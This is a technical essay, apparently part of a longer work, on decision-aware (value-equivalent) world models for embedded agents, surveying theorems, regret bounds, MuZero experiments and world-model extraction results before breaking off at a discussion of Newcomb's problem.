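Grimm and colleagues open their 2021 paper on proper value equivalence by writing that "representing the world in all its complexity is a hopeless endeavor," so an agent must be able to ignore whatever is irrelevant to its purposes. The same could be said in a discussion of embedded agents. Applied to the problem of realizability, this remark becomes an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

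1. An agent uses its model only to choose actions.
2. To choose well, it needs at most the values of the policies it is choosing among.
3. Many models give those values, and some of them are far smaller than the true one.
4. So the agent's model class doesn't have to contain the true world. It only has to contain one of these models.

### Who holds the premises

Value equivalence starts from the claim that a model serves only to choose actions. In 2020 Grimm and colleagues argued that models should count as different only if they differ on the policies and functions the agent will actually apply them to. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hold a qualified version of this view in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?*. They surveyed recent work on world models, including video generators, and argue that a model meant for decision-making should be judged by whether it supports the right decisions,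 since a model can produce convincing video and still be a poor guide to control. They add that video quality is a fair test for a model meant to generate video.

The qualification matters because an agent usually also uses its model's predictions to judge whether the model is any good. The delivery robot's model gives the right values but represents the advertising screen as permanently dark. It assigns probability zero to a lit lamp, so Bayes' rule eliminates it the first time a lamp lights up. The premise is true only of an agent that scores its models some other way.

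The premise about values rests on the optimality theorem for proper value equivalence. It holds as a claim about what is sufficient, not what is necessary, since the robot's first two battery models showed that an agent can choose well with less.

The robot's small battery table, which leaves out the advertising screen, illustrates the premise about small models. Grimm and colleagues point out that equivalent models serve a planner equally well, so the agent can pick the simplest. *Minimal Value-Equivalent Partial Models for Scalable and Robust Planning* (2023) applies the idea to partial models, which cover only some features of the environment, and proves that planning in a value-equivalent partial model loses no value. The proof takes one line, because the definition of such a model already requires its optimal policies to be optimal in the environment. The theorem therefore doesn't establish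 whether a given world has a small model of this kind. The battery on its own has none, since only the true model is right about all of the robot's policies. Small equivalent models exist where much of the world makes no difference to the agent's rewards, which seems true of our world.

The argument's conclusion goes further than any of these works. Arumugam and Van Roy come closest in *Deciding What to Model* (2022), where they call value equivalence "perhaps unavoidable" for a computationally bounded agent whose environment probably exceeds what it can represent. Grimm et al. (2020) are more cautious and write that in general we should not expect a model class to contain a model with zero value-equivalence loss.

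### A weaker assumption of the same kind

The argument does not require the model class to contain the true world, but it still makes an assumption about the true world, namely that the class contains a model with the right values.

A model covers a world, relative to a fixed set of policies, if it gives the right values for those policies in that world. Ordinary realizability requires the true world to be identical to some model in the class, while the new assumption requires only that some model in the class cover it. Both guarantees still depend on what the true world is, and the theorem guarantees nothing for an agent whose class doesn't meet the assumption.

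The new assumption is much easier to satisfy. The small battery table covers every world in which the battery and the rewards behave as it describes, whether the screen is dark or shows the news. One small class can therefore cover unlimited numbers of large worlds, which largely answers the argument from size. But the table doesn't cover a world in which cold weather drains the battery, and the robot's designer has to hope that the true world isn't like that.

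Grimm and colleagues also define value equivalence as agreement with a true model, which they assume describes the agent's interaction with the environment perfectly. The agent doesn't need to have this model, but the model has to exist as a Markov decision process over a given set of states, which is a real restriction.

Suppose the robot's battery always survives the first delivery after a recharge and always runs down on the second. If the robot records only whether the battery is full or low, it finds that a full battery survives half of all deliveries, just as in the original example. Under the recharging policy, though, a full battery is worth 7.01 just after a recharge and 6.68 one delivery later. "Full" therefore has no single true value for a model to match, so value equivalence over these two states is undefined.

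Adding the number of deliveries since the last recharge to the state fixes the example, but someone has to know that this variable is missing. Using the agent's whole history as the state would work in general, but no history occurs twice, so the agent could learn nothing without assuming which histories are alike. Grimm and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a well-defined state, and that an agent generally receives only observations and has to construct its own state from them. For an embedded agent, a state that makes the world Markov may be as unattainable as a complete model.

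### When no model in the class is equivalent

If no model in the class has exactly the right values, we can ask how much an approximately right one costs. Let v_π be the value function of policy π in the environment and ṽ_π its value function in the model. Suppose that for every policy, applying the model's Bellman operator once to v_π gives a result within ε of v_π in every state. Let Δ be the largest gap between ṽ_π and v_π in any state. Since ṽ_π is left unchanged by the model's own operator, we can split the gap in two:

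ṽ_π − v_π = (T̃_π ṽ_π − T̃_π v_π) + (T̃_π v_π − v_π)

The first bracket applies one operator to two functions that differ by at most Δ. The operator averages over next states and discounts by γ, so this bracket is at most γΔ. The second bracket is at most ε by assumption. Hence Δ ≤ γΔ + ε, which gives

Δ ≤ ε / (1 − γ)

A planner then picks the policy π̃ that is best in the model. The model may undervalue the optimal policy by up to Δ and overvalue π̃ by up to Δ, so π̃ is worse than the optimum by at most 2Δ, which equals 2ε/(1 − γ).

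With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the values can be off by 10 and the policy can fall 20 short of optimal. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy has a value above 100, so the loss can be a fifth of the maximum. The bound is tight. Suppose one action earns 0.6 at every step and another earns 0.4, while the model assigns 0.5 to both. The model's error is 0.1, and a planner that breaks the tie the wrong way loses 0.2 per step, for a discounted total of 20.

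An ε of 0.1 is also harder to reach than it looks, because when values range from 0 to 100, an error of 0.001 in a single transition probability can shift the Bellman update by 0.099.

Grimm, Barreto and Singh's *Approximate Value Equivalence* (2022) develops this into a general theory. Previously, value equivalence guaranteed performance only for models with exactly the right values for all deterministic policies. The paper shows that an error of ε after k Bellman updates of the relevant value functions gives a value error of at most ε/(1 − γ^k). The calculation above is the case k = 1. For k = 10, an error of 0.1 gives a value error of at most 1.05. This smaller bound requires the model to be that accurate over ten steps. A one-step error of 0.1 can grow to 0.96 over ten steps, which brings the bound back to 10.

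The agent also doesn't know the true value functions, so it has to train its model on others. Grimm, Barreto and Singh measure how far the value functions lie from the training functions. If every value function is within 0.05 of some training function, even a model with no error on the training functions can have a one-step error of 2 × 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 0.1 on the value functions. That allows almost the same loss of 20.

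They also prove that if rewards and functions are bounded, any model satisfies any of these tests at a large enough error tolerance. Even a poor model class therefore has a finite bound, but whether that bound rules anything out depends on how close the class comes to the truth. In their experiments, an agent with little capacity sometimes did better by fitting a few functions accurately than by fitting many badly. *Selective Dyna-style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (2020) reports a worse result for models of the environment's dynamics. On Acrobot, a simulated gymnast on a high bar, planning with a large enough model could speed up DQN, a standard algorithm that learns values directly from experience. Planning slowed learning when the model was too small to represent the dynamics.

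### An agent with one state

At each step a light shows 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if it presses the button with the same number. An agent that looks at the light gets this reward every step, for a discounted return of 100 at γ = 0.99.

Suppose the agent's models all have a single state. Such a model can assign a reward to each button but can't make the reward depend on the light. Its best estimate is 0.5 for both, because each button gives a reward half of the time. The agent is then indifferent between the buttons and gets an average reward of 0.5 per step, half of what is possible.

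The agent's model is correct about every policy it can represent. All of these policies ignore the light, and the model correctly values each at 50, measured before the light comes on. More data won't change this, since the payoffs from either button look like tosses of a fair coin, as the model predicts.

The model's error is large if we include the light in the state. For the policy that presses the matching button, the model's Bellman update is off by 0.5 in both states, so ε is 0.5 and the bound allows a loss of 100, the entire achievable return. The actual loss is 50. The model counts as perfect or useless depending on which states and policies we test it on, and the agent can run only the test that its model passes.

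### Compressing beliefs about the true world

Arumugam and Van Roy consider an agent that may be too limited for even an exactly value-equivalent model. The agent acts in a Markov decision process for K episodes of H steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1. The standard Bayesian method, Thompson sampling, draws a new complete model at the start of each episode.

An agent that uses Thompson sampling never stops trying to learn everything. Arumugam and Van Roy imagine N separate problems that run in parallel and respond to the same actions, where the rewards in the nth problem are at most 1/n. With N = 1,000, the total reward per step is at most 7.49, of which the first 100 problems contribute up to 5.19. An agent that ignored the other 900 would lose at most 2.30 per step, but Thompson sampling keeps gathering information about all 1,000.

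Their alternative, value-equivalent sampling, uses rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression. It asks how few bits about an original a compressed version can keep if the average error must stay below some limit. Here the original is the true model, about which the agent has beliefs, and the error is the square of the largest difference between the two models' Bellman updates, over a chosen set of policies and functions. The designer sets the limit D. In each episode the agent does the following:

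1. It works out the compression that keeps the fewest bits about the true model with an average error of at most D.
2. It draws a complete model from its beliefs and compresses it.
3. It follows the best policy for the compressed model.
4. It updates its beliefs about the true model.

The regret, averaged over the agent's prior, is at most

√(Γ × K × R(D)) + 2 × K × H × √D

R(D) is the number of bits the compression keeps at the start. Γ is an upper limit on the squared regret per bit that the agent learns about the compressed model. Arumugam and Van Roy assume that such a limit exists and leave the proof to later work. The first term grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so its average per episode shrinks toward zero. The second term is the lasting loss from using a simplified model. With H = 10 and D = 0.0001, this loss is at most 0.2 per episode, out of a possible reward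 of 10. The designer can also fix the number of bits the agent can acquire, and the bound then uses the smallest error achievable with that many bits.

This guarantee lets the agent aim at a compressed model it knows to be wrong, which seems to support the argument, but the agent's prior must still include the true model. The bound averages over worlds drawn from that prior, which Arumugam and Van Roy take to range over every reward function and every transition function on a known set of states and actions. If the world isn't Markov on those states, or if the prior rules it out, the bound doesn't apply.

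The limit on bits also leaves most of the agent's computation unlimited. It restricts how much information the compressed model can carry about the true one, but the agent still draws complete models and updates its beliefs about them. For the robot with the advertising screen, a single complete model is a table of 8.8 trillion numbers, and the beliefs are a probability distribution over such tables. An embedded agent that can't hold one complete model can't run this algorithm as written. Arumugam and Van Roy leave open how to build a practical version for large problems, here and in a shorter companion paper, *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their result shows how good a simplified model can be for an observer who knows the model being simplified.

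### Scoring models by the values they predict

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression* (Ayoub, Jia and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that works with the models directly. The algorithm also provides a way to score models without requiring them to predict observations, which the robot with the dark screen lacked.

The agent keeps a set of models that are consistent with its data. Before each episode, it picks the model under which it could get the most reward and plans with it, which gives a policy and an estimated value for every state. During the episode, it records the estimated value of each state it reaches. Afterward it finds the model whose predictions of these values have the smallest total squared error, and it keeps every model whose predictions are close enough to the best one's. If the estimated values don't depend on the screen, being wrong about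 the screen doesn't increase a model's squared error.

Ayoub and colleagues prove that an agent can't get stuck by evaluating its models against values that came from an imperfect model. For families of models that mix d fixed components in unknown proportions, the regret after T steps of experience, in episodes of H steps, is at most of order d√(H³T), up to logarithmic factors, whatever the number of states. No algorithm can guarantee better than order √(HdT), which is smaller by a factor of about H√d.

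Experiments suggest that scoring models by value isn't enough on its own. When occasional random actions replaced the optimistic choice of model, the value-based method did worse than conventional model fitting.

The proof assumes that the true transition model belongs to the family. *Prior-dependent analysis of posterior sampling reinforcement learning with function approximation* (2024) shows that errors in predicted value are also enough to bound the regret of Thompson sampling, but it makes the same assumption.

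The two battery models show why the method needs the assumption. Suppose the family contains only survival probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the truth is 0.5, and a full battery is worth about 0.7 more than a low one. Each time the battery survives, the squared error of the 0.4 model grows by 0.1 more than that of the 0.6 model, and each time it runs down the reverse happens. The difference between their total errors is a random walk with no drift, like the Bayesian robot's log-odds. Meanwhile, the squared differences between the two models' predictions add up by about 0.02 per delivery and eventually exceed any fixed threshold. The set then contains only the model that fits better at the moment. If this is the 0.4 model, its predicted value from a full battery is 6.49, while the true optimum is 6.90. This violates the method's requirement that its estimate never be too low.

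The proof seems to hold under a weaker assumption. Suppose the family lacks the true model but contains a model m that, for every state and action, correctly predicts the expected value of the next state under the optimal value function of any model in the family. The agent's estimates are always such optimal value functions, so the values it records average out to m's predictions, and m stays in the set just as the true model would. The optimal values in m are also the true optimal values, because m's own optimal value function is among those on which it agrees with the world. The highest optimal value in the set is therefore at least the true optimum. The rest of the calculation should also carry over, because it compares models only on these same functions.

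If this is right, it is the best support the argument has, because it gives a learning algorithm with vanishing regret per step whose class only has to contain a model with the right values. It also shows that enlarging the family can either satisfy the condition or break it, since each added model is another candidate for m but also adds a value function on which m must be exactly right. Once the family includes the true model, the condition always holds, because the true model qualifies as m.

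### Guarantees relative to what the agent can represent

A defender of the argument can reply that comparing a bounded agent with the true optimum was a mistake. This reply can draw on the 2020 paper by Grimm and colleagues. Suppose an agent can represent only certain policies, and approximates every value function as a weighted sum of fixed features. A model that is equivalent to the true one for those policies and features is then as good for this agent as any other model, including the true one, because the agent cannot use the differences.

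The agent with one state is an extreme case. All of its policies ignore the light, so it would earn 0.5 per step even with the true model. Measuring its regret against the policy that matches the light penalizes it for failing to do something it can't do. The Bayesian log-loss bound already compares an agent only with its own hypotheses, and this isn't considered a flaw.

This reply is right that an embedded agent shouldn't be expected to do as well as an agent larger than itself, since every possible agent would fail that test. But the results so far don't meet even the relative standard without further assumptions. The log-loss bound holds in every world, and its counterpart for decisions would be a proof that, in any world, the agent earns nearly as much as the best policy available to it. The result for features instead requires a model that is equivalent to the true one for the agent's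 policies and features, and a limited class may contain none. Even a model that is as good as the true one for a given agent may not lead it to the best policy it can represent, because an agent that approximates values with a few features can plan badly even with a perfect model. Value-equivalent sampling and value-targeted regression both have stronger guarantees, but these depend on an assumption about the truth. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which describe only part of the world, are a different attempt to weaken that assumption.

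A relative guarantee also doesn't specify what the agent should be able to represent. In the light example, one more state would double the agent's earnings from 50 to 100, but the guarantee holds with or without that state. Nothing in the agent's model indicates that the extra state would help, since the model already accounts for everything the agent can measure. Here, the designer has to decide that the light matters.

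## Dependence on a chosen set of policies and a reward

In the light example, the agent's model lacked a state it needed. A decision-aware model can also go wrong when it has the right states. The guarantees cover a stated set of policies and a single reward, and someone has to choose both before training.

The choice of policies is circular. An agent learns a model to find the best policy. To be sure that planning in the model will find it, the designer has to include that policy in the training set before anyone knows which one it is.

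### Leaving out one policy

As Grimm and colleagues argued in 2021, a designer can't safely leave out even one deterministic policy, because it may be the only optimal one. The delivery robot has four such policies, since it can deliver or recharge in each of two battery states. Suppose the designer leaves out the recharging policy, which delivers on a full battery and recharges on a low one, and the model is correct except that recharging a low battery leaves it low. The table gives the values starting from a full and a low battery.

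| Policy | In the environment | In the broken-charger model |
|---|---|---|
| Always deliver | 4.27 and 3.00 | 4.27 and 3.00 |
| Always recharge | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Recharge when full, deliver when low | 0 and 3.00 | 0 and 3.00 |
| Deliver when full, recharge when low | 6.90 and 6.21 | 1.82 and 0 |

The model gives the correct values for all three policies in the set. Always recharging earns nothing whether or not the charger works, so that policy can't reveal the fault. A planner that uses the model picks "always deliver" and earns 4.27 starting with a full battery, when 6.90 was possible.

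Including the best policy in the set isn't enough either. Suppose the set contains only the recharging policy, and the model is correct except that it assigns slow delivery a reward of 1 instead of 0.3. The recharging policy never delivers on a low battery, so the model values it correctly. But the model also values "always deliver" at 10, so the planner picks that. Safe planning requires a model that values the best policy correctly and doesn't overvalue any of the others.

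A robot that overvalues slow delivery will try it, earn 0.3, and have data that contradict its model. But a robot that believes its charger is broken never recharges, so it never collects the data that would correct it. The optimistic method of Ayoub and colleagues takes advantage of this difference, because most of its mistakes are ones that experience corrects.

### How many policies are enough

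The safe choice is to include every deterministic policy. With 4 actions in each of 10 states, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 of them, and with 20 states there are about 1.1 trillion.

The original, one-step definition of value equivalence needs only four policies, one for each action, because every other policy is a mixture of them. But it also needs a set of functions, and nobody knows in advance which functions a planner will compute and apply Bellman operators to on the way to the best policy either. The safe choice is to cover all functions, for which ten are enough, one for each state. Four policies, ten functions and ten states make 400 equations. A model of this problem has 40 rewards and 360 free transition probabilities, which is also 400 numbers, so only the true model satisfies the equations. Covering all policies and functions this way therefore removes the freedom to use a different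 model, which made value equivalence attractive.

Proper value equivalence keeps some of that freedom but loses the shortcut. The broken-charger model passes for both "always deliver" and "always recharge", but this doesn't guarantee that it passes for a policy that combines the two actions, because that policy's value isn't a mixture of their separate values. Still, the agent doesn't need all million policies. For each state and action, every policy adds one linear equation on the same ten free numbers (a reward and nine probabilities), so at most ten policies per pair add a new constraint. At most 400 well-chosen policies therefore impose the same constraints as the full million. Choosing those 400 requires the policies' true values, which the agent would need a correct model to work out.

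Grimm and colleagues suggested in 2020 that an agent could get around this by refitting its model while it improves its policy. The agent then trains the model on the functions its planner actually reaches, and may find the relevant set along the way. MuZero works roughly like this. How well the approach works depends on how accurate the model stays for policies other than the one that collected its data.

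### How far MuZero's model reaches

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured this directly. They trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander (a simulated spacecraft landing) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and saved each agent's network at several stages. The dynamics in all three are deterministic, so a starting state and a sequence of actions fix the rewards. They measured the error for a sequence as the absolute difference between the discounted reward it earns and the discounted reward the model predicts. For a policy, they compared the averages of the earned and predicted rewards over the sequences the policy would produce.

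The first test was the easiest case, in which the model evaluates the policy that collected its training data. The prediction horizon was at most the number of steps the model was unrolled in training, which was 10 in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. Errors were close to zero at short horizons and grew steadily at longer ones, so the models were not value equivalent even for the agent's own policy.

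Next they ranked every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and of 4 actions in the other two environments (256 sequences per state in each) by how likely the agent was to choose them. The model's error increased as the sequences became less likely, in all three environments and at every stage of training.

Most of those sequences are ones that no sensible agent would choose, so errors about them might do no harm. He and colleagues therefore also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate about the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the later and better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ much, and the mismatch was larger with a 50-step horizon. These errors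 bear directly on the circularity, because searching deeper in a model won't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it is better.

They then tested the search itself. MuZero's search picks, at each point in its tree, the action a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × π(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the estimated value of the action, which MuZero rescales to lie between 0 and 1, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries at that point, and c is about 1.25. The policy prior π(a) is the probability that the policy network gives the action. After 100 tries, an untried action with a prior of 0.01 gets a bonus of about 0.13, while the same action with a prior of 0.5 would get 6.3. The search therefore rarely tries actions that the policy network doesn't favor.

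He and colleagues replaced this prior with a uniform one, which they call free search, and replaced the value network's estimates at the ends of branches with random continuations inside the model. Free search with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some degree but performed far worse than free search with the true model. With the policy prior restored, planning with the learned model outperformed the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than planning with the true model did. It gave no improvement in Breakout. Besides speeding up the search, the prior kept it among actions that the model had learned about, so in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps the model's errors along the searched paths were smaller with the prior than without it.

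He and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to agents that train their models with additional losses. The three environments were also small and deterministic. In these settings, the model was accurate only for policies close to the agent's current one.

MuZero nevertheless plays Go and chess at a superhuman level, so a model that is accurate only in a neighborhood of the current policy must often be enough. Each round of planning finds a slightly better policy, the agent collects data with it, and the neighborhood moves. This can reach the best policy when a chain of small improvements leads there, but it can stall when two changes help only together. For example, a robot that has to fetch a key in one room to open a door in another gains nothing from only fetching the key or only going to the door, and a model trained on robots that do neither may be wrong about robots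 that do both.

### When the reward changes

The designer chooses a reward as well as a set of policies, and the model can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect that reward. For example, a machine might have four buttons and two lamps, x and y. Each press sets both lamps and ends the round. The reward is 1 if lamp x is lit.

| Button | Lamps after pressing it (x, y) | Lamps in the model (x, y) |
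|---|---|---|
| A | on, on | on, off |
| B | on, off | on, on |
| C | off, on | off, off |
| D | off, off | off, on |

The model predicts x correctly, so it gives every policy its true value, but it predicts y incorrectly for every button. Suppose the reward then changes, and the agent earns 1 if lamp y is lit. An agent that plans with the model will press B or D and earn 0, while pressing buttons at random would earn 0.5 on average. Before the change, no measure based on the reward could have detected the errors about y.

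The agent can fix this by retraining, and here it needs only a few presses to learn which buttons light y. If it had kept a record of both lamps, it could even refit its model without pressing anything, but that record would contain exactly the information the model was meant to let the agent leave out.

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, measured how MuZero copes with new rewards on a larger problem. They used Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as pushing an object or picking it up. They compared MuZero with a Q-learning agent that has no model, and with a version of MuZero that also learns to reconstruct images. The agents trained on 10 or 45 of the tasks for 50 million steps and then faced tasks with unfamiliar rewards, first without further training and then with 10 million more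 steps. The table gives the success rates.

| Training tasks | Agent | Trained tasks | New tasks, no further training | New tasks, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Q-learning | 85.2% | 6.8% | 80.1% |
| 10 | MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% |
| 10 | MuZero with reconstruction | 97.8% | 25.0% | 97.5% |
| 45 | Q-learning | 55.9% | 10.8% | 78.1% |
| 45 | MuZero | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |
| 45 | MuZero with reconstruction | 74.9% | 18.5% | 81.7% |

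MuZero's success rate falls sharply when the reward changes and recovers after retraining. Anand and colleagues suggest that value-equivalent models may be poorly suited to new tasks because training makes them over-represent whatever the old tasks rewarded. Their results support this explanation only weakly. Learning to reconstruct images, which should make the model capture more than reward, made almost no difference before retraining. The agents also had to discover the new reward, which would be hard even with a perfect model of the arm. Reconstruction and two similar losses did help on unseen levels of 16 video games, where the rules and rewards stay the same. They raised MuZero's normalized score from 0.50 to 0.57, 0.63 and 0.64, respectively.

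The agent also performs badly until retraining finishes, which these numbers don't measure. This matters if its mistakes in the meantime are permanent.

Another remedy is to train the model on several rewards at once. For a fixed policy, the value under a reward of x + y is the value under x plus the value under y, both in the environment and in the model. A model with the right values for all policies under x and under y therefore has the right values under every weighted sum of the two.

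The model can still be wrong about rewards outside the training set. Suppose a fifth button lights both lamps or neither, with equal probability, and the model predicts that it lights exactly one, equally likely to be either. The model is right that each lamp is lit half of the time. But if the reward becomes 1 when the lamps match and 0 otherwise, the button earns 1 every time and the model predicts 0. Adding this third reward to the training set would fully determine the model's probabilities for the button, because four possible outcomes have only three free probabilities. In general, N possible outcomes require N − 1 independent rewards, so the 20-lamp advertising screen would require 1,048,575.

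### Competence at many goals requires a transition model

With enough rewards, then, only the true model passes. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a stronger version of this, which applies even to an agent that has no explicit model. Their agent is a policy that takes a goal as an input and returns an action. They assume the following:

- The world has finitely many states, and the agent sees the state it is in.
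- The transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- There are at least two actions, and the agent doesn't randomize.
- For every goal made of up to n successive steps, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would.

The goals include either-or goals, which the proof uses to infer probabilities from the agent's choices. For example, the robot could be given a goal that it meets either by moving left first and having the battery survive at most k of the next 10 deliveries begun on a full charge, or by moving right first and having the battery survive more than k. The true survival probability is 0.5, so the best first move is right for every k up to 4 and left from 5 onward. An observer who knows nothing about batteries can see where the choice switches and conclude that the probability is about one half. Repeating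 this for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition table.

Richens and colleagues show that for a true probability P the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and n = 101, an optimal agent's choices determine the probability to within 0.07. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the error bound rises to 0.10. For an optimal agent with n = 10,001, the bound is 0.007.

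Under these goals, model errors that were harmless before can lead to bad decisions. The robot's model with a survival probability of 0.4 led to the best delivery policy. But if the robot uses this model to bet on whether the battery will survive more than 45 of 100 deliveries, it bets against survival and wins 18% of the time, while betting on survival would win 82% of the time.

The goals have to extend over several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next state reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

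The test of the method used a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of a random policy, and longer records made them competent at longer goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any agent. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the average error shrank roughly as 1/√n.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gives a theorem for this more realistic case. The agent may randomize, and it only needs low regret on average over the either-or goals. If the average regret is δ̄, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

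t/√n + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/n

where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) and t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) for any γ between 0 and ½. With γ = 0.25, n = 10,000 and δ̄ = 0.05, the first two terms come to 0.017 and 0.075. Since c is always less than 1, the limit never falls below δ̄, however long the goals are. Richens and colleagues' limit does go to zero for longer goals, but they require competence at every goal in the test set.

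The average is also less informative in large worlds. The probabilities of moving to each of the |S| states sum to 1, so they average 1/|S|. An agent that knows nothing and always bets that a transition will be rare has an average regret of only about 1/|S|. An observer would infer from its choices that every transition has probability zero, which is wrong by 1/|S| on average. With a thousand states, an agent that knows nothing can therefore have an average regret of 0.001. Richens and colleagues' limit is also weak for rare transitions. For a transition with probability 0.001, an optimal agent's choices determine that probability with an error smaller than 0.001 only if n is above about 2,000.

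Richens and colleagues left open what happens when the agent doesn't see the whole state. Nayebi replaces transitions with tests, each specifying a sequence of actions and an event, and the agent bets on whether the event will happen. To have low average regret, the agent has to bet correctly on most tests that aren't close to even odds, and its memory has to distinguish histories that call for opposite confident bets.

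An agent can choose the best bet without knowing the exact probabilities. It should make the same bet on an event with probability 0.7 as on one with probability 0.9, and Nayebi constructs two worlds in which the best bet is the same on every test although the probabilities differ. To recover the probabilities, the tester has to offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and then vary that chance. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is here the average regret on these choices. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, this bound is 0.0225, so the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15. Each lottery is in effect another reward, so the agent's knowledge grows with the set of rewards, as the model of the lamps did. *General Agents Contain World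 Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also extends the original theorem to randomizing agents and partly hidden states.

### Does this apply to every general agent?

The theorems apply to an agent that is competent at goals covering every transition. A robot that can deliver to any of a million addresses may still be wrong about every lamp on the advertising screen, because none of its million goals involves the screen. Nayebi states that the structure an agent must have depends on the family of tasks, and that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

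The number of goals matters less than what they distinguish. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) extracts models from agents that learn to estimate the value of each action for each goal. In versions of the four rooms grid, one goal was enough to extract the model when moves were deterministic, 4 when wind could blow the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. On Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, agents trained on four goals had rough value estimates, with a normalized squared error of 0.57, yet the extracted model's error was 0.00012.

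A single goal can reveal that much because a deterministic action's value, once we subtract the reward and divide by the discount factor, is the value of the square it leads to. If no two squares have the same value, this identifies the square. In the four rooms, nearly every square's distance from the goal affects its value. The method can't identify which lamps are lit on the advertising screen, because a lit lamp and a dark one have equal value for every delivery.

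An agent can also be competent in some parts of its environment and not others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) certifies transitions one at a time. If an agent passes the either-or goals for a particular state, action and next state, the probability of that transition can be inferred from its choices, whatever it does elsewhere. On this account, an agent has accurate knowledge of the parts of the world that its goals test and may have none of the others.

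The theorems also take the set of states as given, so the recovered world model covers only what the state description contains. The robot's battery alone, described as full or low, meets all of Richens and colleagues' assumptions. A robot that is competent at every goal about its battery must have an accurate model of the battery, but the theorem implies nothing about the streets, the customers or the screen.

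Richens and colleagues note that in domains where an agent can't learn an accurate model, it has no guarantee of succeeding at long-horizon goals. An embedded agent that is much smaller than its world can't hold an accurate transition model of all of it, so if the theorem's other assumptions held, it couldn't be competent at every goal there. Such an agent can still use a decision-aware model, but only for a limited range of goals. This limit applies to any agent that size, so it isn't an objection to decision-aware models in particular, but it does mean that a small model can't serve every purpose that a complete one would.

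The most promising reply works within the limit. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, study models that predict well only for the states and actions linked to things a user might want done. They prove that an agent able to carry out such intentions, given in language and not tied to one task, must have a partial predictive model of this kind. To handle several tasks at once, they define links that hold across a distribution of tasks, and they extract partial models from large pretrained ones. In simulated tabletop robotics, planning with the partial models had fewer branches to search and earned higher rewards than planning with full models. The reduction in branches can be large. Looking five steps ahead with 10 actions means considering 100,000 sequences, which falls to 243 if only 3 actions are relevant.

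This is a good answer when future tasks resemble the ones the designer had in mind. It handles a change from lamp x to lamp y if both were on the list of things a user might ask for. It doesn't help with a request nobody anticipated, which requires the agent to learn about parts of the world it had good reason to ignore.

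## Worlds that respond to the agent's policy

The guarantees for decision-aware models share an assumption that is easy to overlook. Written out over actions, the Bellman operator for a policy π is

(T_π v)(s) = Σ π(a | s) × [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′) ]

where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. The policy enters only through the weights π(a | s). The rewards r and the transition probabilities P are the same for every policy, so an action has the same consequences whether the agent always takes it or takes it once in a thousand steps. The models that Grimm and colleagues define rest on the same assumption.

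*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample. Suppose a company tests a self-driving car by having it choose randomly each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving probably performs better. The company then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars yield and start cutting them off, so trips take much longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment correctly measured the effect of careful driving in traffic that didn't expect it.

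Recommendation systems have the same problem, because people avoid clicking on a cat video if they know the system will then show them nothing else. Trading rules have it too. A fund that always buys on the last day of the month pays more than an occasional buyer would, because other traders learn the rule and buy the day before.

An environment that responds to the agent's past actions is easier to model than one that responds to its policy. If a driver cuts in because the car yielded to him a minute ago, a model can include that event in the state. But if he cuts in because he has read about this type of car, he is responding to its policy, and a single unusual action by the car will not change his response. This matters especially for embedded agents, because their policies are facts about the world they live in. Other people and machines can read the agent's source code, observe copies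 of the agent, or remember how it behaved.

Bell and colleagues formalize this as a Newcomblike decision process, a Markov decision process in which the rewards r(s, a, π) and the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a, π) may depend on the whole policy. The environment can respond to the policy in any way, so the theory also covers people who react irrationally, unlike a game-theoretic model with rational players.

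### Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor

The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. An agent faces an opaque box and a transparent box that contains $1. It can take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already put $10 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and nothing otherwise. When the opaque box is full, one-boxing pays $10 and two-boxing pays $11. When it is empty, they pay $0 and $1.

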